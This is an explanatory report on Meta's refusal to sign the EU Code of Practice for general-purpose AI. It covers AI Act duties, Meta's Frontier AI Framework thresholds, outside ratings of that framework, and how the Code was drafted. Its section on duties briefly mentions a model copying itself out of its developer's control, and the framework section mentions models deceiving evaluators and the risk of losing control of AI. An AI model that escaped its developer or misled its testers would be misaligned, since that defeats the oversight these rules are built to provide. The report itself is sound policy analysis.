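# Meta's refusal to sign the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

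## What the EU requires of general-purpose AI models and what signing the Code does

On 18 July 2025, Meta, which develops the Llama models, said it would not sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, calling the Code overreach. Signing is voluntary, but Meta still had to comply with the EU's AI Act.

That law is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Much of the Act concerns AI systems with a particular use, such as screening job applicants. Chapter V (Articles 51 to 56) covers the large models on which other companies build such systems. EU legislators amended the Act in July 2026 through a simplification law known as the Digital Omnibus. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the full Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the legislators changed the article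 on codes of practice but not the duties and dates for model providers.

### Which models and which companies

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many different products. The definition contains no number, but the European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act through its AI Office, gives a threshold in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer) and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data takes about that much computation. The threshold is only an indicator,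 so a speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 operations falls outside the definition if transcribing is all it can do well.

The guidelines are dated the same day as Meta's refusal. They do not bind providers, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines' interpretation, so a company that rejects it may have to defend its own in court.

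A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, "whether for payment or free of charge". Giving a model away or being based in California therefore doesn't exempt Meta. According to the European Commission, placing a model on the market includes uploading it to a public repository for download and building it into a chatbot or mobile app that people in the EU can use. A developer can avoid being the provider by supplying its model outside the EU and clearly excluding its use on the EU market. If another company nevertheless builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, that company becomes the provider instead.

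### Systemic risk and the 10^25 presumption

The heavier duties apply only to models with systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale along the value chain. The impact may come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

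Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is classed as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined in the Act as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission may also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it judges equivalent. Because capabilities are hard to compare, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total, one hundred times the Commission's indicator for a general-purpose model. The Commission must adjust this threshold when technology makes that necessary, but it is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 in the European Commission's *Article 51*.

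The European Commission counts the main training run, later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including discarded samples, toward the compute threshold. It excludes computation for safety testing and failed experiments. In distillation, where developers use a larger parent model to train a smaller one, it also excludes the parent's training. A distilled model can therefore fall below the threshold even if its parent is far above it. The presumption would not then apply, though the Commission could still designate the model.

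A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will cross it. Companies plan their computing budgets in advance, so they can learn this before training starts. The provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission will not remove a model from the class because of safeguards the provider has adopted or plans to adopt, however thorough, because it regards them as part of managing a risk that still exists.

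### The duties

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results ready for the AI Office. The provider must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including honouring rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining. It must also publish a summary of its training content, using a template from the AI Office. Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

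For models with systemic risk, Article 55(1) adds four duties:

- To evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model fail or misbehave, and a record of the results.
- To assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use.
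- To track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission reads this as covering serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's parameters and a model's copying itself out of the company's control.
- To ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The article adds little detail to these four duties, and it does not define expressions such as "state of the art" and "adequate", on which much depends. The European Commission adds that assessment and mitigation must be continuous from the start of the main training run and proportionate to the risk, but this still gives a company little guidance on which tests to run or whom to let in to check them. The Code's Safety and Security chapter, with its ten commitments, is the official attempt to provide that guidance. The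 legal argument about Meta's refusal is over whether the chapter only spells out the four duties or adds to them.

### What the open-source exemption covers

The Act sets fewer requirements for providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters, architecture and information on how to use it. They need not keep the technical documentation, prepare the information for downstream companies or appoint a representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary, because publishing a model's parameters reveals little about the data used to train it.

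All of this relief lapses once a model has systemic risk. The table shows how the duties, the exemption and the Code fit together.

| Duty | Article | Open-source model without systemic risk | Open-source model with systemic risk | Chapter of the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | 53(1)(a) | Exempt | Applies | Transparency |
| Information for downstream companies | 53(1)(b) | Exempt | Applies | Transparency |
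| Copyright policy | 53(1)(c) | Applies | Applies | Copyright |
| Public summary of training content | 53(1)(d) | Applies | Applies | None (separate template) |
| Representative in the EU | 54 | Exempt | Applies | None |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | 55(1) | Does not arise | Applies | Safety and Security |

An open-weight release, in which a developer publishes a model's trained parameters for anyone to download, run and modify, does not automatically qualify. The licence must let people freely access, use, modify and redistribute the model. According to the European Commission, a licence does not qualify if, for example, it limits use to research or non-commercial purposes, or requires a further licence once a product passes a certain number of monthly users. Charging for access also disqualifies a model. The Commission allows narrow safety terms if they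 are proportionate to the risk and do not single out particular groups of users.

### What the Code is

Under Article 56, the AI Office must encourage codes of practice covering the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Independent experts wrote the Code in a process with many outside participants, and it was published on 10 July 2025, eight days before Meta's announcement. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of the member states, have since confirmed that the Code is an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

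The Code has three chapters, written by different authors, and a provider can sign each one separately. The Transparency and Copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, and the Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few whose models carry systemic risk. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 other signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI's partial signing matters for judging Meta's reasons because it shows that a company that objected only to the copyright rules, or only to the safety rules, could have signed the rest.

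In July 2025, Article 56 also gave the Commission a stronger power. It could approve a code by a formal implementing act and so give it "general validity within the Union", a phrase the article did not explain. The Digital Omnibus removed that power, and *Article 56 Codes of Practice*, a copy of the current wording kept by the firm Holistic AI, no longer includes it. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes the result. It can still impose common rules on all providers if no code was ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate, but the Code was ready and has passed its assessment.

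### What signing changes

Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the Act, providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard adopted at the Commission's request. Complying with one gives a provider a presumption of conformity, as far as the standard covers the duty in question. This means that the regulator must start from the assumption that the provider complies. Signing the Code does not create that presumption. The European Commission draws the same contrast in its guidelines and describes a code as a temporary tool until such standards arrive. According to the Code's own statement of objectives, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

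Signing the Code gives a company an easier way to show that it complies with its legal duties. The Commission has committed to focusing its enforcement on whether a signatory adheres to the Code, and it may treat commitments the company has carried out as a mitigating factor when setting a fine. It also promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other ways of showing compliance. A signatory gets these benefits only if it carries out the commitments, and if it opts out of a chapter, it loses them for the duties that chapter covers.

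The drawback of signing is that a company gives up the open wording of Article 55 for a specific list of commitments, and the AI Office can check its conduct against each one. A company that expects to satisfy the Act by other methods, or that thinks the list is too long, has a reason not to sign, even though it must then explain how it complies.

Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), a provider that neither adheres to the Code nor follows a harmonised standard need only "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". The European Commission asks for more in its guidelines. It expects such a provider to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they ensure compliance, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with those in the Code. It also warns that the provider may receive more requests for information and for access to evaluate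 its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the provider works.

The gap analysis is a non-binding example, but it shows how the Code can affect companies that refused to sign it. A regulator that has one detailed account of adequate practice will tend to compare every other account with it. But departing from the Code does not in itself breach the Act. The legal question for Meta is whether its own measures meet Article 53 and, for any model with systemic risk, Article 55.

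### The dates

The duties in Chapter V have applied since 2 August 2025 to every model that reaches the EU market from that day on. The European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when its powers to demand information, evaluate models, order measures and impose fines began. It still expected companies that were training a systemic-risk model for release in the EU on 2 August 2025 to notify it within two weeks, and it invited providers who foresaw difficulties to say how and when they would comply. The Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

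Under Article 111(3), providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They do not have to retrain these models or make them unlearn data if that is impossible or if retrieving information about the training data would be a disproportionate burden. But they must disclose and justify any such cases in the copyright policy and the training summary.

The extra time covers an older model throughout its life, which the European Commission takes to include the main training run and any further development by the same provider, before or after release. On that reading, a company that fine-tunes a model from early 2025 and releases an improved version in 2026 keeps the 2027 deadline. If the company instead does a new main training run and releases the result after 2 August 2025, that counts as a new model and the later deadline does not apply.

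## Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025

When Meta refused to sign the Code, it already had the Frontier AI Framework, a safety policy for its most advanced models. In it, Meta sets out which catastrophes it wants to prevent, how it tests whether a model could help cause one, and when it would withhold a model or stop developing it. The closer these rules came to the Code's Safety and Security chapter, the less Meta would have had to change to sign.

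### The Seoul commitments and the version in force

Meta wrote the framework to meet a voluntary commitment it made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where it and fifteen other companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company undertook to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The company had to define thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain how it would keep risks below them. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds. A company could base its thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use a model, but it had to be possible to assess whether a model had crossed one.

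Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025 and linked it to the Seoul promise in the announcement, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025). The same text was still in force on 18 July. The change log in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the policy that later replaced it, lists only an initial version of 3 February 2025 and version 2.0 of 7 April 2026. A copy of the February text in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, is labelled "Version 1.1", but it has the same date and Meta describes it there as the first iteration, so the number doesn't indicate a later revision.

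The framework covers only Meta's most capable models, which Meta defines in two ways. In the opening section, Meta (2025) applies the framework to forthcoming models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, the same wording as in the Seoul commitments. In the appendix, it defines frontier AI as models that exceed those capabilities. A model that only matched the most advanced ones would therefore be covered only by the first definition. Neither definition includes a computing threshold like the AI Act's 10^25 operations.

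### From catastrophic outcomes to capabilities

Meta's framework starts with a catastrophic outcome that the company wants to prevent. Meta then describes threat scenarios, which are the ways someone could use a model to cause that outcome, and identifies the enabling capabilities a model would need for each scenario. It begins testing with those capabilities.

Meta gives several reasons for starting from outcomes. It argues that the same capability can be used for good or harm, so its presence alone is little evidence of danger. The outcomes worth preventing also change more slowly than the technology, and starting from them lets the company concentrate on the most urgent dangers. Most developers start from capabilities instead. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, judges in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that capability thresholds are easier to measure than direct estimates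 of risk, but it credits outcome-based thresholds with linking a model to the eventual harm.

The framework contains six outcomes, three for cybersecurity and three for chemical and biological weapons (CB), with eight threat scenarios between them.

| Outcome | Threat scenarios | Example of an enabling capability |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber 1: automated end-to-end compromise of a corporate-scale network that follows best security practice | A model automates a whole operation, such as ransom or theft of critical trade secrets, far more cheaply than black-market services or in a short time | Solving complex hacking challenges at the level of a professional |
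| Cyber 2: automated discovery and exploitation of critical unknown flaws in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them | A model finds and exploits flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find, far more cheaply than black-market services | Reliably finding and exploiting flaws in complex real-world code |
| Cyber 3: widespread economic damage through long-running fraud and scams at scale | A model runs whole scams, from winning a victim's trust to moving the money, far more cheaply than black-market services | Completing tasks that need many steps of planning and the use of software tools |
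| CB 1: spread of known medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill | Small groups acquire enough scientific and practical ability for complex work; small groups consistently carry out complex laboratory protocols | Summarising technical information for non-experts |
| CB 2: spread of high-impact biological weapons, equivalent to known agents, to highly skilled people | A well-resourced group obtains a high-impact agent and scales up production; such a group improves a medium-impact agent to match a high-impact one | Doctoral-level proficiency in the relevant specialty |
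| CB 3: development of high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities by highly skilled people | A group with extensive resources meaningfully accelerates work on a novel agent | Use of biological design tools |

Meta published only examples of the enabling capabilities and left out the detailed steps of each scenario because it was still working out how to balance transparency with security. Readers can therefore see the risks that concern Meta, but they don't have enough detail to reproduce its tests.

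To enter the framework, an outcome had to satisfy all four of Meta's criteria, each of which keeps something out:

- Plausible. Meta must be able to trace a causal pathway to the outcome and write at least one threat scenario that it can simulate. This excludes dangers that people can describe but can't yet test.
- Catastrophic. The harm must be large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible. Biased answers or a single successful scam don't qualify, though Meta says it assesses a wider range of risks outside this framework.
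- Net new. Existing tools must be unable to produce the outcome at that scale, at that cost or in the hands of that kind of actor. This excludes attacks that criminals can already mount on the same terms. Fraud is an old crime, so it can qualify only because a model might make it much cheaper or more widespread.
- Instantaneous or irremediable. The damage must arrive at once, or no feasible measure can stop it from following. This excludes harms that build up slowly enough for people to correct them, such as a growing dependence on AI in everyday decisions.

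All the remaining scenarios involve people misusing a model, and none covers a model that escapes its developer's control. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve such policies by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists six companies that cover automated AI research and two, xAI and the South Korean company Naver, that cover loss of control. Only G42, from the United Arab Emirates, also limited its policy to weapons and cyberattacks. Meta considered automated AI research only as something that might strengthen a model's other capabilities, and it treated deception as a possible source of misleading test results. It added loss of control as a separate field in 2026.

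### Three thresholds and the meaning of "uniquely enable"

Meta sorts models by uplift, meaning how much they would help someone carry out a threat scenario beyond what that person could do without the model.

| Threshold | When a model reaches it | Access and security | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | It would uniquely enable at least one threat scenario, and Meta can't mitigate that risk in the planned deployment | Only a small number of experts have access, with protection against theft as far as "technically feasible and commercially practicable" | Stops development |
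| High | It gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario but doesn't enable anyone to complete one | Only a core research team has access, with protection against theft | Doesn't release the model, and applies mitigations to bring the risk down to moderate |
| Moderate | It gives no significant uplift | Depends on the release strategy | Releases the model, with mitigations that depend on test results and the release strategy |

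Meta's written promise to stop development went further than some competitors' policies. METR found conditions for halting development in seven of the twelve policies, including Meta's, but not in those of Amazon, xAI or Nvidia.

The strength of the promise depends on the words "uniquely enable". Meta defines a uniquely enabling model as an "essential controlling factor", meaning that the threat scenario would not occur without that particular model. To reach the critical level, a model must first have all the enabling capabilities for a scenario at a sufficient level. Further tests must then show that it could carry out the scenario, and there must be no substitute for it.

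Taken literally, that last condition is very hard to meet. Suppose a rival has released a model that can automate an attack on a corporate network, and Meta's next model can do the same. The scenario could already occur without Meta's model, so Meta's model doesn't uniquely enable it. On this reading, only the first model to reach a dangerous capability could be critical. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, raises the same problem in a short critique, *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025). It asks whether the existence of another model with the same ability, or of a small group of experts who could design a bioweapon unaided, would be enough to keep a model below the threshold.

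Such a model doesn't meet the high threshold either, because a model classed as high by definition doesn't enable anyone to complete a scenario. Whether Meta would then class it as moderate depends on how it measures uplift. Meta describes uplift studies as comparisons with a control group that has textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. Against that baseline, a model no better than one already available gives little uplift, however dangerous both may be. The baseline also rises as new models are released, including Meta's own. Measuring risk this way is defensible, since withholding a model achieves little if people can download an equally capable one. But this method measures what Meta's release adds to the existing danger, and several small additions could each be classed as moderate.

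### From critical back to high

A model classified as critical risk can later be reclassified. Each threat scenario describes one essential part of the path to a catastrophe, so the path is blocked if a model can't carry out that part. Other obstacles may remain even if it can, and Meta wants to look for them before it abandons the model. It therefore pauses development, applies what mitigations it can, and runs a new threat-modelling exercise.

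If the exercise reveals a further obstacle, Meta adds it to the framework as a new threat scenario and tests the model again. A model that can't carry out the new scenario can move to high risk in the next version of the framework. This fits Meta's own definitions only if the old scenario no longer counts as potentially sufficient by itself to cause the catastrophe. If the exercise reveals no further obstacle, development stays on hold until Meta finds adequate mitigations.

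The reasoning is sound, since an attack that succeeds in a simulation may fail in the real world. But the procedure also lets Meta change the test after a model has met it, when the company has already paid for much of the training. Meta needs no outside approval and sets no limit on how often it may repeat the step. The main restraint is that Meta still may not release a high-risk model, so the step only allows further development. The Seoul commitments add a weaker restraint, in that companies promised to explain publicly any change in their approach.

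### A hypothetical model

For example, if Meta plans to build a model with strong coding skills and publish its weights, the team first chooses a reference class, a set of comparable models from Meta and its competitors to track progress against. If the team expects the new model to go well beyond the existing frontier, it also runs a threat-modelling exercise in advance.

The team then tests an early checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. For Cyber 1, it checks whether the model can solve professional-level hacking challenges. The model solves only the easy ones, so the team rules out the scenario for now and training continues. A later checkpoint also solves the hard ones, so the team gives it the software tools an attacker might use and has it attack a simulated corporate network with every security update installed.

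Suppose the model breaks in and finds valuable files quickly, but needs a human expert to get from one machine to the next. It gives significant uplift without completing the scenario, so its risk is high and the framework bars Meta from releasing it. The team then trains the model to refuse such requests and tests it again. These tests have to reflect the planned form of release. Anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model, so for an open-weight release, it would have to keep refusing after retraining before the risk could count as moderate. If Meta offered the model only through its own chatbot, filters on its servers might be enough.

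Suppose the model completes the whole attack for a few hundred dollars, which no other model or method can do. If Meta can't mitigate the risk, it classifies the model as critical and pauses development. At a workshop, experts point out that the simulation left out the security staff who would normally watch the network and interrupt the attack. Meta adds a scenario with live defenders, the model fails, and Meta lowers the classification to high. Development can resume, but Meta still can't release the model until mitigations reduce the risk to moderate. Meta might never have paused development if a competitor's model could already carry out the same attack as cheaply.

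### Who decides, and on what basis

Meta's own staff make all these judgements. The research or product team reviews the remaining risk, with a multidisciplinary group if needed, and "a leadership team" then approves the release or asks for more testing or stronger mitigations. Senior decision-makers make the final decision on whether uplift is significant. Meta did not name a post with this responsibility until the 2026 revision. External experts take part where Meta considers it appropriate, but the framework gives them no veto.

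Meta sets no numerical thresholds that would limit this discretion. It argues that the science of evaluation is not robust enough to provide definitive measures of uplift or a fixed score at which enabling capabilities become sufficient. It also has no fixed set of tests, and chooses them according to a model's capabilities and the latest research. Meta says it tests a first checkpoint and typically repeats the tests near the end of training, but METR did not include it among the nine companies whose policies specify when and how often they evaluate models. The lack of numbers was common, since METR singled out only xAI and the start-up Magic for relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks. However, the Seoul commitments called for thresholds whose breach can be assessed, and at Meta that assessment depends on the opinion of people inside the company.

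For any model below the critical risk level, Meta considers both risks and benefits when deciding how to develop and release it, though it concedes that neither can be measured precisely. It gives no rule for trading one against the other. Benefits can't formally justify releasing a high-risk model, because Meta rules that out. They could still influence how a model is classified, because the same process decides whether uplift is "significant".

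Meta says it intends to keep releasing models openly, in line with these procedures. It argues that openness helps safety because outside researchers can examine the models, and their findings improve Meta's own assessments. In its announcement, Meta also calls open-sourcing AI essential to American economic leadership and national security. Yet it lists better monitoring of open models after release among the problems that still need research. By the summer, the intention to release models openly was less firm. Two weeks after the refusal, Fortune (2025) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was urging care over what the company open-sourced.

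### How outsiders rated the framework

The Center for AI Policy published its critique on 6 February 2025, three days after the framework, and gave no score. It welcomed Meta's admission that some models may be too dangerous to release, but objected that the framework omitted risks from autonomous AI agents and that the word "uniquely" was ambiguous. It also criticised the requirement that a model possess all the enabling capabilities for a threat, because a model that helped with only one important step would escape certain mitigations. This criticism is true of the critical threshold but less true of the high threshold, which a model can reach by significantly improving performance on key tasks.

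SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in risk management, released scores for AI companies' risk management frameworks on 17 July 2025, the day before Meta's refusal. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), SaferAI assessed each framework against 65 criteria. A company scored 0% on a criterion if its framework did not mention the principle, and 100% if its implementation was exemplary. Meta received 22%, behind Anthropic (35%) and OpenAI (33%) but ahead of Google DeepMind (20%) and xAI (18%). SaferAI rated none of them better than "weak".

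The scores are low partly because SaferAI takes its standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop them. In a later round, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment and governance. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have reached 51%, so much of the shortfall was avoidable. The researchers caution that scoring involves subjective judgement and that a company's written commitments may not match its conduct.

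The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for binding AI regulation, published the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025), also on 17 July. Six experts graded the conduct of seven companies in six domains, using 33 indicators and evidence from late March to late June. Meta came fifth with a D, or 1.06 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. It received D+ for its safety framework and for current harms, D for risk assessment and for information sharing, D− for governance and accountability, and F for existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

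The D+ for the framework was one of Meta's two best grades and matched those of Google DeepMind and xAI. SaferAI supplied the analysis for that domain, so the grade doesn't independently confirm SaferAI's rating. In the institute's first index, from December 2024, Meta had an F for safety frameworks and an F overall, with a score of 0.65, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. Meta had not yet published a framework then. The institute also changed its indicators between editions, so the framework may not account for the whole improvement.

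Meta's standing did not improve much afterwards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept the top three places in the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Kulp (2025) reported in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that Meta had again earned some of the worst grades. On these ratings, Meta's written policy was weak but close to the industry norm. Its low overall position came more from its governance, conduct and disclosures.

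### What Meta published about Llama 4

On 5 April 2025, two months after the framework, Meta released the weights of two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. The model card, *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E*, has a short passage on critical risks. Meta says there that it used expert-designed tests to assess whether Llama 4 could meaningfully increase an attacker's ability to plan or carry out a chemical or biological attack, but it doesn't report the results.

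The account of cyberattacks is fuller and follows the framework's method. Meta used threat modelling to identify the capabilities an attacker would need, built challenges to test for them, and ran these on Llama 4 and comparable models. The tests covered automating attacks, finding and exploiting security flaws, and automating harmful workflows. Meta concludes in one sentence that the Llama 4 models "do not introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes".

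Meta's model card reports scores to a tenth of a percentage point for mathematics, coding and scientific reasoning, but for the dangerous capabilities it gives no scores, descriptions of individual tasks or comparisons with the other models Meta tested. The passage on these capabilities doesn't name the framework or place Llama 4 at any of its thresholds, although the release of both models implies that Meta judged them to be moderate risk. In its summer index, the Future of Life Institute counted only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as reporting substantive tests for capabilities linked to large-scale risks. It advised Meta to strengthen its risk assessments and publish the evaluations in its next model cards.

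## The drafting of the Code and Meta's refusal in July 2025

In February 2025, when only the second draft was out, Meta first said publicly that it would not sign the Code. The drafters changed the text considerably over the next five months, but Meta's public objection stayed almost the same.

### How the experts wrote the Code

The Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to write the Code, and they began work in September 2024 (Euronews, 2025). According to their *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald et al., 2025), the AI Office chose them for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests. Five chairs and eight vice-chairs led four working groups. One group handled transparency and copyright, and the other three wrote the safety commitments. Matthias Samwald's group covered risk assessment, Yoshua Bengio's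 covered technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake's covered governance inside companies.

About 1,000 people took part through plenary sessions, workshops and surveys. The experts received 427 submissions in an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

Model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory with the German group LobbyControl, reports that Meta was invited, along with Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Civil society organisations had one dedicated workshop, after the third draft, when the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible. Google, however, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed model developers.

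Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying and relied partly on anonymous sources, but the chairs also list the provider workshops as part of the process, so there is little doubt that providers had extra access. Its effect on the text is harder to establish. The access gave Meta a chance to explain its objections to the drafters privately, and in more detail than it ever did in public.

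The experts published a first draft in November 2024 and a second in December. They had planned the third for the week of 17 February but published it on 11 March, as Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported. The final text was due on 2 May but came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties for model providers began to apply.

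### Meta's objections to the early drafts

In September 2024, Meta backed an open letter about AI regulation in Europe. The letter concerned data protection law, though it is sometimes treated as part of the dispute over the Code. Fortune (2024) reported that the signatories objected to recent decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation, which they said had made it unclear what data companies could use to train AI models. Privacy regulators had recently pressed Meta into halting its plan to train on data from European users. The letter shows that Meta was already complaining about unpredictable European rules, but it is little evidence of Meta's views on the Code, which did not yet have a first draft.

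Meta began criticizing the Code itself in early 2025, in a confidential lobbying paper on the second draft. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes Meta as calling the draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU. The quoted phrases don't identify any measure Meta wanted the experts to remove.

Google and Microsoft were more specific in their own papers, which the same investigation describes. Both asked, in identical words, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to be moved from the list of risks that companies had to assess to an optional list. Both also argued that the copyright measures would reverse the burden of proof by making developers show that they had complied with the law. Like Meta, they claimed that the draft went beyond the AI Act.

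Meta made its objections public on 4 February 2025, the day after it published the Frontier AI Framework. Joel Kaplan, its new head of global affairs, said at a Meta event in Brussels that the Code would add rules that "go beyond the AI Act in ways that are, frankly, unworkable". *Meta top official warns penalising US companies will not make EU competitive* (Kroet, 2025) reported that Meta would not sign the draft "as it stands today". Agence Europe's *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is “infeasible”* (2025) reported that Kaplan also complained of unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source models.

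Later that month, at the Munich Security Conference, Kaplan warned that Meta would turn to Donald Trump whenever it felt that the Commission was treating it unfairly (Hetzner, 2025). His warning was about EU enforcement in general, but in April the American government's mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing the Code itself. The experts also faced pressure from the other side. In March, lawmakers who had helped shape the AI Act worried that the Commission might water down its rules to satisfy American technology companies and the Trump administration (Fortune, 2025).

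In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, a commentary published shortly before the final text, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) treat Kaplan's February remarks as a decision not to sign and infer that Meta's position had little to do with what the Code contained. Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Oueslati, who works on AI governance at the nonprofit The Future Society, both wanted a strong Code. Their description goes further than Kaplan's remarks, which applied only to the draft at the time and left Meta free to sign a different one.

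Nemitz and Oueslati are more convincing on why a company might threaten not to sign. Some officials had begun to measure the Code's success by how many large technology companies signed it, so a company could use the threat of refusal to push for weaker terms. This may help explain Kaplan's remarks in February, when the experts were still drafting. It explains less about Meta's refusal in July, when the text was final and the company could win no more concessions in that round.

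### What changed in the safety rules

The experts had already removed some detail before the third draft. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs said they had worked mainly on refining the commitments, measures and key performance indicators, and less on making the parts fit together. They then dropped the performance indicators from the third draft and told participants not to expect them in the final text. They also acknowledged that the commitments might need adapting for models with freely released weights, because their developers have different tools for managing risk. This was at least a partial response to Kaplan's complaint about open-source models.

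The list of systemic risks changed more than once, according to Torchio and Goodger's *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (2025), a brief for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. The first draft had six risks. The second had a mandatory list and a weaker list of additional risks to consider. In the third, the experts moved large-scale illegal discrimination to the weaker list, as Google and Microsoft had asked. They dropped the two tiers in the final text.

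The number of safety commitments fell from sixteen in the third draft to ten in July. The law firm Freshfields concludes in *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) that the number fell mostly because the experts merged commitments and moved technical material to annexes. The table shows the main substantive changes.

| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 | Change for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
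| Protecting unreleased model weights from theft | At least "SL3", a security level defined by the research organisation RAND, or an equivalent | A security goal that the company sets and justifies itself, with SL3 as an optional reference | Looser |
| Public summaries of the safety framework and Model Reports | Expected for every model, with redactions | Not required for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed | Looser |
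| Checking whether the company's own framework is adequate | A separate commitment | No separate commitment, but an update at least every 12 months | Somewhat looser |
| Types of risk | A mandatory list and a list for potential consideration | No tiers; companies must analyse whether further risks are systemic | Stricter |
| Keeping technical documentation | Until 12 months after the model's retirement | At least ten years after the model's release | Usually longer |
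| Keeping records of serious incidents | Three years | Five years | Longer |

The security change was probably the most valuable to developers. SL3 is the level of security needed to protect model weights from well-resourced non-state attackers. Companies would have had to reach it whatever their own view of the threat, but under the final text they can argue for a different goal that suits the model and the likely attackers.

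The third draft required companies to promise not to retaliate against workers who reported systemic risks to the AI Office. The final text no longer makes this a separate commitment, but sources disagree on whether it still protects whistleblowers. Torchio and Goodger write that the experts removed the protection, while Freshfields lists guarantees against retaliation among the ways signatories must promote a healthy risk culture.

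Developers did not get everything they had lobbied for. A source at an AI governance nonprofit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had resisted external evaluation. The third draft contained a separate commitment to independent assessment before release. The final text dropped that separate commitment, but Torchio and Goodger report that it still requires outside assessment, except for models similarly safe to ones that already comply.

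The same source said this resistance was nothing compared with the industry's resistance to the copyright rules. The third draft, from March, had softened those rules, but the experts made several of them firmer again in the final text. According to Freshfields, they replaced promises to make "best efforts" or "reasonable efforts" with plain commitments. A developer comparing the two versions could therefore reasonably see the final text as better on safety and worse on copyright.

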